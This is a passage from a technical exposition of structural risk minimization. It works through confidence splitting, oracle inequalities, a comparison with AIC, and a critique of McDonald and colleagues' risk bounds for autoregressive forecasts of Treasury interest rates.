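Each bound so far covers a single class that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. To choose an order by structural risk minimization (SRM), the analyst must compare bounds for several classes on the same data.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at the data, list the classes $\mathcal F_1, \mathcal F_2, \dots$ and the limit on the weights in each. Fix one loss cap $M$ for all of them, because risks under different caps are not comparable. Fix the error probability $\delta$ and divide it into shares $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ that add up to at most $\delta$.
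2. In each class, find the predictor $\hat f_k$ with the lowest training error under the capped loss. Every class must predict the same targets.
3. Compute the complexity term of each class, $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,c\,\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F_k)$, from an exact formula, an upper bound or a simulation.
4. Compute the confidence term of each class from its own share, $3M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_k)/(2n)}$.
5. Add the training error and the two terms, and choose the order with the smallest total.
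6. Report that total as the upper limit on the chosen predictor's risk, at confidence level $1-\delta$.

Each bound covers every predictor in its class, so the analyst can use ordinary least squares in step 2, even though it ignores the cap on the loss. This works as long as the weights stay within their limit and the training error uses the capped loss.

The list of classes can be infinite. Because losses are never negative, the search can stop once the penalty of every remaining class exceeds the lowest sum of loss and penalty found so far (Sutherland, 2024, *Nonuniform Learning*).

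For a time series, the effective sample size $\mu$ replaces $n$ in steps 3 and 4. If every order uses the same blocks, long enough for the highest order, the analyst can subtract the part of $\delta$ that blocking uses up once and split the rest among the orders.

### Splitting the error probability

Suppose an analyst computes a 95 percent bound at each of five orders and reports the smallest. Each bound fails in at most 5 percent of samples, but the chance that at least one of the five fails can be as high as 25 percent. Choosing the smallest also favors bounds that fail, because a bound fails when some predictor's training error is misleadingly low, and a low training error makes the bound small.

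The shares solve this through the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the bound at order $k$ fails with probability at most $\delta_k$, and the shares $\delta_k$ sum to at most $\delta$, then all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, including the one at the chosen order.

For a list of $K$ orders, the analyst can give each order the share $\delta/K$. An endless list needs shares that shrink, and a common choice is

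$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

which works because $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$. With these shares, $\ln(2/\delta_k)$ equals $\ln(\pi^2/(3\delta)) + 2\ln k$. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so

$$3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_k)}{2n}} \;\le\; 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\pi^2/(3\delta))}{2n}} + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

Only the last term, the confidence term, depends on $k$. With 10,000 observations and $M = 1$, it is 0.043 for the first class on the list and 0.078 for the hundredth. Sutherland concludes that if the sample is large compared with $\ln k$, there is essentially no penalty for not knowing the right class in advance.

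The inequality also gives a version of SRM that does not depend on the confidence level. This version drops the constant term and minimizes training error plus the complexity term plus $3M\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Sutherland points out that dropping the constant term requires the same loss range in every class, which a common cap $M$ ensures.

### An example with five orders

Suppose we have 10,000 independent observations, with features that are uncorrelated on the sample and have average square 1. The candidate classes use the first 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The loss is squared error capped at $M = 1$, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The training errors in the table are invented. The complexity terms come from the exact formula for this class, and the shares come from the rule above, where $k$ is the position on the list.

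| Order | Training error | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.411 |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.058 | 0.474 |

The totals use unrounded terms. SRM chooses order 5, and with 95 percent confidence the risk of that predictor is at most 0.380. Going from order 2 to order 5 lowers the training error by 0.08 and raises the two penalty terms by a combined 0.047. Going from order 5 to order 10 lowers the training error by only 0.02 and raises the penalty terms by a combined 0.050.

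If the analyst had committed to order 5 before seeing the data, the limit would have been 0.367, so choosing among five orders raised it by 0.013. Adding higher orders to the list would not require many more fits, because from order 60 upward the complexity term alone exceeds 0.380.

### Choosing the weight limit in the same way

The analyst may not take the weight limit $B$ from the fitted weights, but can use SRM to choose among several limits fixed in advance. Sutherland uses limits that double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each entry in the list then pairs an order with a limit, and its share can be $\delta$ times the order's weight times the limit's weight.

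Suppose the best predictor at order 5 has a weight vector of length 3. The smallest limit on the list that allows it is 4, so its complexity term is four times 0.107, or 0.427. If the analyst had known to set the limit at 3, the term would have been 0.320. Rounding up to the next limit at most doubles the complexity term, provided the weight vector is at least as long as the smallest limit. Splitting $\delta$ again raises the confidence term from 0.054 to 0.064.

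With a fine enough list, the penalty is roughly proportional to the length of the weight vector. Sutherland notes that this is close to standard regularization, which adds a multiple of the squared length to the training error. Penalizing the length or its square gives the same set of solutions as the multiplier varies, so SRM is one motivation for standard regularization.

### The oracle inequality

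The bound at the chosen order limits the risk of the selected predictor, but it does not tell us how that predictor compares with the ones SRM rejected. Bartlett and colleagues prove a result that does. Suppose that for each class there is an estimate $\tilde R_k$ of the risk of $\hat f_k$ that is rarely much too low:

$$P\big(R(\hat f_k) > \tilde R_k + \varepsilon\big) \le A\,e^{-2q\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0,$$

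where $A$ and $q$ are positive constants. The number $q$ acts like a sample size, since a larger $q$ means a more reliable estimate. Define the penalty

$$C_k = \tilde R_k - \hat R_n(\hat f_k) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{q}},$$

and let $\hat f$ be the predictor that minimizes training error plus penalty. If each $\hat f_k$ has the lowest training error in its class, then

$$\mathbb E[R(\hat f)] - R^* \;\le\; \min_k\Big\{\mathbb E[C_k] + \Big(\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_k}R(f) - R^*\Big)\Big\} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2eA)}{2q}}.$$

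The second part of the expression in braces is the approximation error of class $k$. By the theorem, SRM therefore does nearly as well as the best trade-off between approximation error and expected penalty. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares SRM with a choice that requires knowing the true risks.

The proof takes four steps. Write $T_k = \tilde R_k + \sqrt{\ln k/q}$ for the penalized total at order $k$.

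1. The risk of the selected predictor can exceed its total by more than $\varepsilon$ only if this happens at some order. By the union bound, the probability is at most

$$\sum_k A\,e^{-2q(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\ln k/q})^2} \le A\,e^{-2q\varepsilon^2}\sum_k\frac{1}{k^2} \le 2A\,e^{-2q\varepsilon^2}.$$

2. Integrating this probability over $\varepsilon$ shows that the risk of the selected predictor exceeds its total by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2eA)/(2q)}$ on average.
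3. The smallest total is no larger than the total at any fixed order $k$, which equals $\hat R_n(\hat f_k) + C_k$. Since $\hat f_k$ minimizes training error, this is at most $\hat R_n(f_k^*) + C_k$, where $f_k^*$ is the predictor with the lowest risk in the class.
4. The predictor $f_k^*$ does not depend on the data, so its average training error equals its risk. The average smallest total is therefore at most $\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_k}R(f) + \mathbb E[C_k]$. Adding the excess from step 2 gives the theorem.

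Bartlett and colleagues print $\ln(eA)$ in the last term, which leaves out the factor of 2 from step 1.

For Gaussian complexity, $\tilde R_k$ is the training error plus the complexity term. The single application of McDiarmid's inequality described earlier shows that the condition holds with $A = 1$ and $q = n/(9M^2)$. The penalty is then the complexity term plus $3M\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, as in the version of SRM without a confidence level. The last term of the theorem is $2.76M/\sqrt n$, or 0.028 in the example.

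The theorem accepts any estimate that satisfies the condition, including the error on a held-out sample. For classifiers, Bartlett and colleagues also propose the maximal discrepancy, the largest amount by which any classifier's error rate on the first half of the sample exceeds its error rate on the second half. To compute it, the analyst flips every label in the first half and refits the class. If the best classifier gets a fraction $e$ of the altered sample wrong, the maximal discrepancy is $1 - 2e$. The condition then holds with $A = 3$ and $q = n/21$.

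Koltchinskii proves an oracle inequality that holds with high probability instead of on average. It compares SRM with an ideal rule that uses the expected largest gap between training error and risk in each class. SRM with the random-sign penalty does at least as well as the best trade-off in which the penalty is five times that gap plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Koltchinskii also lets each class have its own sample size, which is useful when higher orders leave fewer effective observations.

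The usefulness of an oracle inequality depends on how closely its penalty matches the actual overfitting. If the penalty is far larger, the theorem guarantees a good balance only between approximation error and an overestimate of the overfitting.

### Why Akaike's criterion chooses a different order

For least squares with noise variance $\sigma^2$, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) amounts to adding $2\sigma^2 d/n$ to the training error of a model with $d$ weights. On average, the training error is lower than the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs by this amount. In the example, the order-20 fit gives a noise variance estimate of about 0.195.

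| Order | Training error | AIC-type penalty | AIC-type total | SRM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.00004 | 0.4000 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.00008 | 0.3001 | 0.413 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.00020 | 0.2202 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.00039 | 0.2004 | 0.411 |
| 20 | 0.195 | 0.00078 | 0.1958 | 0.474 |

AIC chooses order 20. Its penalty there is about 280 times smaller than the complexity term.

AIC estimates the average error that the least-squares predictor will make on fresh outcomes, assuming a constant noise variance. The estimate can be too high or too low. SRM minimizes an upper limit on the risk that holds with 95 percent confidence for every distribution of the data and every predictor in the class. An analyst who wants the lowest expected error and trusts the assumptions of least squares should follow AIC. An analyst who must guarantee a maximum risk should choose order 5, which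 lowers the limit from 0.474 to 0.380.

In this example, order 20 almost certainly predicts better than order 5, which SRM chooses. Adding ten useless features would lower the training error by about 0.0002 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Going from order 10 to order 20 lowers it by 0.005, so the added features must carry real information. If the least-squares formulas hold, the risk is about 0.196 at order 20 and about 0.220, or 12 percent higher, at order 5.

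AIC and SRM disagree mostly because their penalties shrink at different rates, $1/n$ for AIC and $1/\sqrt n$ for SRM. If the training errors stayed the same while the sample grew, AIC would prefer order 20 to order 10 from about 800 observations, while SRM would need about 1.9 million. Sutherland explains that minimizing a loose bound biases the choice toward simple models, and that a bound with the slow rate cannot adapt to problems where the fast rate is attainable.

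The constants in the bound also affect the chosen order. Using the looser contraction factor $2c$ instead of $c$ would double the complexity terms in the example and make SRM choose order 2, with a total of 0.476. A bound with complexity terms a quarter of their present size would make it choose order 10. The order therefore depends on how tight a bound has been proved, as well as on the data, whereas Sutherland would prefer an algorithm that "works well whether we're smart or not".

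Bartlett and colleagues obtain the faster rate by using sharper concentration inequalities, which replace the terms $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ and $1/\sqrt n$ with terms proportional to $\ln k/n$ and $1/n$. But the constants are 8,192 and 13,096, so with losses between 0 and 1 the bound is uninformative for fewer than 13,096 observations. *Complexity regularization via localized random penalties* instead reduces the penalty by taking the supremum only over predictors that perform well on the data. In the example, this would exclude predictors that no sensible fitting method would choose because they are much worse than the fitted one.

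Oracle inequalities also exist for least-squares penalties. *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (2025) proves one for regression with random-sign noise. Each candidate model has its own weight in this result, much like the shares of $\delta$ in SRM.

AIC can keep a useless feature however large the sample is. If one candidate model differs from another only by an extra useless feature, and the noise is normal, that feature lowers the training error by more than $2\sigma^2/n$ in about 16 percent of samples at any $n$, and AIC keeps it in those samples. The Schwarz criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with $\ln n$, so this mistake becomes rarer as the sample grows. BIC also chooses order 20 in the example.

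### Does the theory justify a preference for simplicity?

Users of SRM often cite Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg argues that learning theory can support a version of it, "trade fit for simplicity", without assuming that the world is simple. The argument concerns collections of classifiers that are too rich for empirical risk minimization, such as polynomial separators of any degree. This collection has infinite VC dimension, but it is the union of a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension.

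SRM provides two guarantees for such a collection. The risk of the selected predictor is at most its training error plus the penalty of its class, so the analyst can judge the predictor from the data. The risk is also at most that of the best predictor in the collection plus twice the penalty of the first class that contains that best predictor. Sterkenburg argues that one should aim for these guarantees and should therefore trade fit for simplicity, because obtaining them requires it.

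Sterkenburg supports the claim that the trade is necessary by proving that empirical risk minimization cannot provide this kind of guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension.

1. Pick any classifier in the class as a reference. For a sample of size $n$, choose $2n$ points that the class can label in every possible way.
2. Let each point be equally likely, and let its label agree with the reference classifier with probability two thirds.
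3. In a large sample, about 61 percent of the observations are at points that occur only once. Empirical risk minimization reproduces the labels at these points exactly, including the third or so that disagree with the reference.
4. With probability above $1/45$, the fitted classifier's risk therefore exceeds the reference's by at least $1/48$. The construction works at every large sample size, so no sample size is enough to rule this out.

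This does not prove that every successful method must penalize complexity. Sterkenburg acknowledges that another method, perhaps cross-validation, might achieve similar guarantees.

The main objection is that the guarantees depend on the sequence of classes the analyst chose. In the example, the classes use the first 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 features. If the analyst had listed the same features in reverse, SRM would have been just as valid and might have chosen a different predictor. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) raises the same problem for a version of SRM that penalizes each predictor by its description length in bits. One language might describe a given predictor in 3 bits and another in 100,000. With 10,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, the penalty would be 0.018 in the first language and 2.24 in the second. The book's answer is that no predictor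 is inherently better at generalizing than another. The guarantee requires the analyst to choose the language before seeing the sample, which amounts to committing in advance to a penalty for every predictor instead of to a single predictor.

The philosopher John Norton goes further, concluding that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for facts about the subject. On this view, ordering features by recency works for interest rates only if recent values matter more, and SRM adds nothing to that assumption.

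Sterkenburg replies that SRM is a good strategy even for an analyst who does not believe the assumption, because it can tighten the guarantee a lot and otherwise loosens it only a little. In the example, using only the order-20 class gives a margin of 0.262 between training error and risk. With SRM, the margin is 0.160 if it chooses order 5 and 0.279 if it chooses order 20. The gain grows with the number of classes. For 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, Sterkenburg calculates that the guarantee for class 25 is about half as wide as the guarantee for empirical risk minimization over all 100.

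An analyst's good predictors may still all lie late in the sequence, where the guarantees are weak. Sterkenburg answers that SRM will usually reveal this. If it selects an early class with a high training error, the margin is narrow, so the predictor really is poor. If it selects a late class, the sequence was probably a bad match for the problem. In both cases the analyst has reason to start again with another sequence.

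Starting again with a new sequence requires fresh observations, because the guarantees do not hold for a sequence chosen after seeing the results. SRM also does not always reveal a poor choice. In the example, it selects an early class with a moderate training error, and nothing in the bound indicates that order 20 would predict better. The argument justifies using some penalty to obtain a guarantee, but it does not establish that a penalty as large as the bound's gives the best predictions.

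## Example: the order of an autoregressive forecaster of interest rates

McDonald and colleagues used structural risk minimization to decide how many past values a forecaster of daily interest-rate changes should use. Without a limit on its weights, an autoregressive class has infinite Gaussian complexity. Machine-learning methods usually limit the weights by penalizing large ones, but economists rarely want to do that, and often they are willing to assume only that the series is stationary. McDonald and colleagues argue that this assumption limits the weights enough, because a stationary autoregression cannot have arbitrary weights.

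### The weights that stationarity allows

An AR($p$) model is stationary when every root of the polynomial

$$Q(z) = z^p - \phi_1 z^{p-1} - \dots - \phi_p$$

lies strictly inside the unit circle, which means that its absolute value is below 1. For AR(1) the only root is $\phi_1$, so the allowed weights form the interval from −1 to 1. Outside the interval, shocks grow instead of fading. With a weight of 1.1, a shock roughly doubles in seven steps.

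For AR(2), stationarity comes down to three inequalities.

1. $Q(z)$ is positive for large $z$ and has no root at 1 or above, so $Q(1) = 1 - \phi_1 - \phi_2 > 0$.
2. In the same way, $Q(-1) = 1 + \phi_1 - \phi_2 > 0$.
3. The product of the two roots is $-\phi_2$, so $\phi_2 > -1$.

The coefficients of the stationary forecasters fill the inside of a triangle with corners $(2, -1)$, $(-2, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The corner $(2,-1)$ is the forecaster $2X_{t-1} - X_{t-2}$, which extends the last movement in a straight line, and $(0,1)$ repeats the value from two steps ago. The forecasters at the corners are not stationary, but stationary forecasters come arbitrarily close to them, so including the corners does not change the supremum.

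Limiting the class to these weights does not increase the approximation error. For any stationary series with finite variance, whether or not it follows an autoregression, the weights with the lowest average squared error satisfy the condition. To see why, let $r$ be a root of the best forecaster's polynomial and write $Q(z) = (z - r)H(z)$. The forecast error is then $Y_t - rY_{t-1}$, where $Y$ is the series that the factor $H$ produces from $X$. Since the weights minimize the average squared error, $r$ must be the best multiplier for predicting $Y_t$ from $Y_{t-1}$. For a stationary series that multiplier is a correlation, so its absolute value is below 1 unless $Y_{t-1}$ predicts $Y_t$ perfectly.

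Ordinary least squares does not enforce the condition, as McDonald and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst therefore has to check the roots of each fitted polynomial, because the bound does not cover a fit outside the region.

### The corners at higher orders

From order 3 upward, the region of stationary weights has curved sides and is no longer convex. The weights $(2.7, -2.43, 0.729)$ give a polynomial with all three roots at 0.9, and $(-2.7, -2.43, -0.729)$ give one with all three at −0.9, so both are stationary. Their average, $(0, -2.43, 0)$, is not stationary, because it multiplies the value from two steps ago by −2.43, and a series that follows this rule grows in magnitude without bound.

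Replacing a set by its convex hull does not change its Gaussian complexity, so we can work with the hull. Adly Fam and James Meditch proved in *A Canonical Parameter Space for Linear Systems Design* (1978) that the hull is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to $p$ dimensions. Its $p + 1$ corners are the polynomials whose roots all equal 1 or −1. They were studying the stability of control systems, which depends on the same polynomials.

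1. For any root $r$,

$$z - r = \frac{1+r}{2}(z-1) + \frac{1-r}{2}(z+1).$$

If $r$ is real and between −1 and 1, the two coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1.

2. Complex roots come in pairs, $r$ and $\bar r$. Multiplying out the two factors gives a weighted average of $(z-1)^2$, $(z-1)(z+1)$ and $(z+1)^2$. The weight on the middle term is $(1 - |r|^2)/2$, which is positive inside the unit circle, and the other two weights are squares of absolute values.

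3. Multiplying all the factors together expresses $Q(z)$ as a weighted average of the polynomials $(z-1)^k(z+1)^{p-k}$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, p$. There are $p+1$ of them.

For order 3 the corners are $(3,-3,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$, $(-1,1,1)$ and $(-3,-3,-1)$. *Inner approximations for polynomial matrix inequalities and robust stability regions* (2011) lists the same corners under a different sign convention.

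### The complexity of the class

For fixed noise, the score of a forecaster is linear in its weights, so the best score over the hull occurs at a corner. Let $\mathbb X_i$ be the $i$-th row of past values, $\phi_j$ the $j$-th corner and $g_i$ the noise. The signed complexity is then exactly

$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F_p) = \frac2n\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{1\le j\le p+1}V_j\Big], \qquad V_j = \sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\langle\mathbb X_i, \phi_j\rangle.$$

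The signed and absolute versions differ at order 2 and above because the triangle does not contain the negative of its corner $(2,-1)$. The risk bound needs only the signed version.

At order 1, the formula for one coefficient gives $\frac2n\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\big(\sum X_{t-1}^2\big)^{1/2}$. At order 2 there are three corners, and the formula for three functions gives

$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F_2) = \frac{1}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[4\Big(\sum X_{t-1}^2\Big)^{1/2} + 2\Big(\sum (X_{t-1}-X_{t-2})^2\Big)^{1/2} + 2\Big(\sum (X_{t-1}+X_{t-2})^2\Big)^{1/2}\right].$$

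Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then AR(1) has complexity $1.60\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ and AR(2) has complexity $3.85\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is larger by a factor of exactly $1 + \sqrt2$. If successive values are correlated, the factor is smaller but never below 2.

McDonald and colleagues do not use the exact AR(2) value. For every order above 1 they apply a maximal inequality to the $p+1$ variables, which gives

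$$\hat G_n^{\,s}(\mathcal F_p) \le \frac{2\sqrt2}{n}\sqrt{\ln(p+1)}\;\max_{j,j'}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\langle\mathbb X_i, \phi_j - \phi_{j'}\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

At order 2 with uncorrelated inputs, this bound is $11.9\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, three times the exact value. The sharper inequality derived earlier reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt2$, to $8.4\,\sigma/\sqrt n$.

The table shows how the complexity, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, grows with the order when the inputs are uncorrelated. The exact value at order 3 comes from the edges and angles of the tetrahedron formed by the four corners. For orders 5 and 10, the table gives a lower bound, which is the complexity of the two most distant corners alone.

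| Order | Length of the longest corner | Complexity | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.60 | (computed directly) |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.85 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 7.36 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 15.8 | at least 17.9 | 85 |
| 10 | 430 | at least 485 | 2,664 |

A class of ten weights whose vector has length at most 1 would have complexity 6.2 in the same units. Stationarity does limit the weights, but the limit loosens very quickly. The longest corner comes from $(z-1)^p$, and its weights are binomial coefficients, so its length is

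$$\sqrt{\binom{2p}{p} - 1},$$

which nearly doubles with each additional past value.

This growth comes from useless forecasters. On uncorrelated data, the order-10 corner forecaster has an average squared error of 184,756 times the variance of the series. No fitting method would choose it, but the risk bound must still cover it. The capped loss of such a forecaster is $M$ on almost every day, and a nearly constant loss cannot match noise, so the cap ought to tighten the bound. The contraction step loses this advantage because it uses only the maximum slope of the loss and not the fact that the cap makes the loss flat for large errors.

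### The risk bound for autoregressions

Putting this complexity into the bound for dependent data, with $c = 2\sqrt M$ for capped squared error, gives the paper's main theorem. For $p > 1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R_n(\hat f) + \frac{4\sqrt{\pi M\ln(p+1)}}{\mu}\max_{j,j'}\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\langle\mathbb X_i,\phi_j-\phi_{j'}\rangle^2\Big)^{1/2} + 3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta')}{2\mu}}.$$

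The set $\mathcal I$ contains $\mu$ rows spaced $2m$ apart, where $m$ is the block length, and $\delta' = \delta - 4(\mu-1)\beta(m)$ as before.

AR(1) has its own corollary, whose constant appears to be wrong. Multiplying the exact complexity by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ and by $2\sqrt M$ gives

$$\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\cdot2\sqrt M\cdot\frac2\mu\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}X_i^2\Big)^{1/2} = \frac{4\sqrt M}{\mu}\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}X_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

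The published term has $4\sqrt{M/2}$ where it should have $4\sqrt M$, so it is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The error is harmless in the interest-rate study because this term is a small part of the total.

### The study of Treasury rates

The data are daily yields on ten-year US Treasury bonds from January 2, 1962 to August 31, 2010. McDonald and colleagues converted them to daily growth rates, the change in the logarithm of the yield, which left 12,150 observations. They capped the squared error at $M = 0.05$, above the largest loss in the series, about 0.034. They used blocks of length $m = 7$, which gives $\mu = 867$ effective observations. The confidence level was 95 percent.

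AIC chose order 36, while the risk bound was smallest at order 1, where it was 0.0079. The paper concludes that AIC is "dramatically overfitting" and that AR(1) is the better choice.

A squared change of 0.0079 corresponds to a move of about 9 percent in one day. McDonald and colleagues note that a forecast of no change would have lost more than this only three times in 48 years. They intend the comparison to convey the size of the limit, but it also shows that the limit on the average loss is loose, since all but three of the 12,150 daily losses were below it.

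### What makes up the 0.0079

Nearly all of the bound is the confidence term. If the mixing correction is negligible, so that $\delta'$ is about 0.05,

$$3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{2\mu}} = 0.15\sqrt{\frac{4.38}{1734}} = 0.0075.$$

This number would be the same for any series and any order with the same cap and number of blocks. The training error and the complexity term together make up only the remaining 0.0004 or so.

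We can estimate the volatility of the series from that remainder. If the growth rates have standard deviation $\sigma$ and AR(1) predicts them only slightly, the training error is about $\sigma^2$ and the published complexity term is about $0.0215\,\sigma$. These add up to the remainder when $\sigma$ is about 0.011, or 1.1 percent a day. Because the published 0.0079 is rounded, $\sigma$ could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The training error is then about 0.00012, so the guaranteed limit is about 65 times the training error.

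McDonald and colleagues report that the results are "fairly insensitive" to the cap $M$. The chosen order is insensitive, but the limit itself is almost proportional to $M$. With a cap of 0.1, the confidence term alone would be 0.015. The theorem also requires the analyst to fix the cap before seeing the data, and McDonald and colleagues do not explain how they chose a value just above the largest observed loss.

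### Could the data have changed the choice?

Moving from order 1 to order 2 can lower the training error by at most the training error of AR(1), which cannot exceed the average square of the series, about 0.00012. With the exact complexities and the corrected AR(1) constant, the penalty rises by $0.043\,\sigma$, or 0.00047, nearly four times the largest possible gain. With the published formulas it rises by 0.0022, about 19 times that gain.

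The table gives the range of totals that any sample with this volatility could produce, assuming nearly uncorrelated changes. The low end assumes that the forecaster fits the sample perfectly, and the high end assumes that past values do not help prediction.

| Order | Complexity term | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predict no change) | 0 | 0.0077 | 0.0077 |
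| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0079 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0091 | 0.0092 |

The ranges do not overlap, so AR(1) would have beaten AR(2) even if AR(2) had predicted every daily change without error. Correlation between successive changes does not alter this, because the complexity of AR(2) is always at least twice that of AR(1), so the penalty still rises by at least 0.0003. The data influenced the choice only through their overall volatility. AR(2) could begin to compete with AR(1) if the standard deviation were above about 3 or 4 percent a day.

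The study omits order 0, which by the same reasoning beats order 1 on every such sample. A forecast of no change also needs a much smaller confidence term, because it is a single function fixed in advance. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group of blocks gives $M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/(2\mu)} = 0.0023$, so the total is 0.0024. This limit requires no fitting and is less than a third of the published one.

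The published bound becomes vacuous at higher orders. With uncorrelated changes, it exceeds the cap of 0.05 at order 7. At order 36, the longest corner has length 21 billion, and even the lower limit on the complexity term is about five million.

### The mixing condition

The theorem applies only if $4(\mu-1)\beta(m)$ is below $\delta$. With $\mu = 867$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta(7)$ must be below about 0.000014, so the series must be almost completely independent of its values seven or more trading days earlier.

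McDonald and colleagues obtained $\beta(7)$ by fitting a long autoregression with normal errors and calculating the mixing coefficients of the fitted model. They call this a generous assumption about the data. For a normal AR(1) process, the condition holds when the coefficient is below about 0.24, as it probably is for daily changes in interest rates. But a fitted model of this kind has constant variance, and McDonald and colleagues note that the variance of the series changes over time and that forecasters usually model interest rates with GARCH, in which today's variance depends on recent squared changes.

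Changing variance matters because the mixing coefficient also measures dependence between the sizes of moves. Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, cite a standard result that $\beta$ is at least $|P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)|$ for any event $A$ in the past and any event $B$ beyond the gap. Let $A$ be a move among the largest 5 percent today and $B$ such a move seven days later. If the two were independent, both would happen with probability 0.0025. If a large move today raises the chance of another one from 5 to 10 percent, both happen with probability 0.005, so $\beta(7)$ is at least 0.0025, more than 170 times the limit. The condition can hold only if the chance after a large move is no higher than 5.03 percent, which is very unlikely for financial series with periods of high volatility.

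Later work by the same researchers on IBM's share price supports this. They estimated a mixing coefficient of 0.017 at a gap of eight days, over a thousand times the limit here, and a day-to-day persistence of 0.996 in the logarithm of the variance. If the volatility of interest rates were as persistent, and an analyst chose blocks long enough for volatility to become nearly independent between them, the 12,150 observations would yield five blocks per group, and the confidence term would be more than twice the cap. This calculation is pessimistic, since daily changes reveal the underlying volatility only imperfectly, but it does suggest that 867 blocks per group is far too many.

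A separate problem affects every order above 0. As we saw when correcting the bound for dependence, the coefficient for AR($p$) forecasters is $\beta(m-p)$, which is $\beta(6)$ for AR(1) when $m = 7$. The gap $m-p$ reaches zero at order 7, so the theorem gives no guarantee for orders 7 and above, which are most of the orders in the comparison and include AIC's order 36.

### The price of choosing among orders

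McDonald and colleagues computed a 95 percent bound at each order and reported the smallest as a 95 percent bound. They do not mention splitting the error probability. If they had split it equally among 36 orders, the confidence term would have been 0.0102 instead of 0.0075, and the bound at order 1 would have been about 0.0105.

Shares that shrink with the order raise the limit much less here. With the shares $6\delta/(\pi^2p^2)$, order 1 keeps about 61 percent of the error probability, and the limit rises only to 0.0083. Arguably, the omission did no harm in this case, because no sample with similar volatility could have moved the choice from order 1 to a higher order.

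### The case against AIC

The objection to AIC is more convincing than the bound given with it. AIC relies on large-sample approximations and, as Lunde and Shalizi stress, its penalty is accurate only when the model is correctly specified. Neither AIC nor the common practice of checking residuals for leftover patterns bounds the risk.

Changing variance also biases AIC toward high orders. Suppose the direction of each day's change is unpredictable, so that no past value helps. Adding one useless past value, $k$ days back, still lowers the training error, on average by about

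$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + \rho_k(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between squared changes $k$ days apart, and $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their variance. The drop grows with $\rho_k$ because an accidental match between two days counts for more when both are volatile. With constant variance, $\rho_k$ is 0 and the drop is $\sigma^2/n$, half of AIC's penalty of $2\sigma^2/n$ per weight. With a kurtosis of 10 (a normal distribution has 3) and a correlation of 0.15, the drop is $2.35\,\sigma^2/n$, which exceeds the penalty, so adding a useless weight lowers AIC on average.

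AIC prefers order 36 to order 1 only if the training error falls by at least 0.58 percent. With the figures just given, adding 35 useless past values would lower it by 0.68 percent on average. So the choice of order 36 could easily be an artifact of changing variance.

The paper doesn't show that this happened, because it includes no test on held-out data. Even if all 35 extra values are useless, the risk of AR(36) is only about 0.7 percent above that of AR(1) by the same formula. A limit 65 times the training error is too loose to detect a difference that small in either direction.

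### Why the authors moved to VC dimension

The 2011 paper ends with the hope of finding similar bounds for vector autoregressions, GARCH models and the wider family of linear state-space models, in which observations depend on hidden variables that change over time, such as the current level of volatility. Describing the region by its corners does not work for these models. McDonald's 2012 doctoral thesis, whose abstract appears in Three-Toed Sloth's *Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2012), applied other bounds to models with growing memory. *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2016) developed those bounds fully using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.

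They give three reasons why bounds of the Rademacher type do not fit. Forecasters do not explicitly restrict the weights of these models, the losses have no upper limit, and the predictions can depend on the entire past. VC dimension removes the first obstacle, since it is finite for linear forecasters with no limit on the weights at all. It also grows slowly with the order. In their bound, the complexity of the AR($p$) class enters mainly through the square root of

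$$(p+1)\ln\frac{2en}{p+1}.$$

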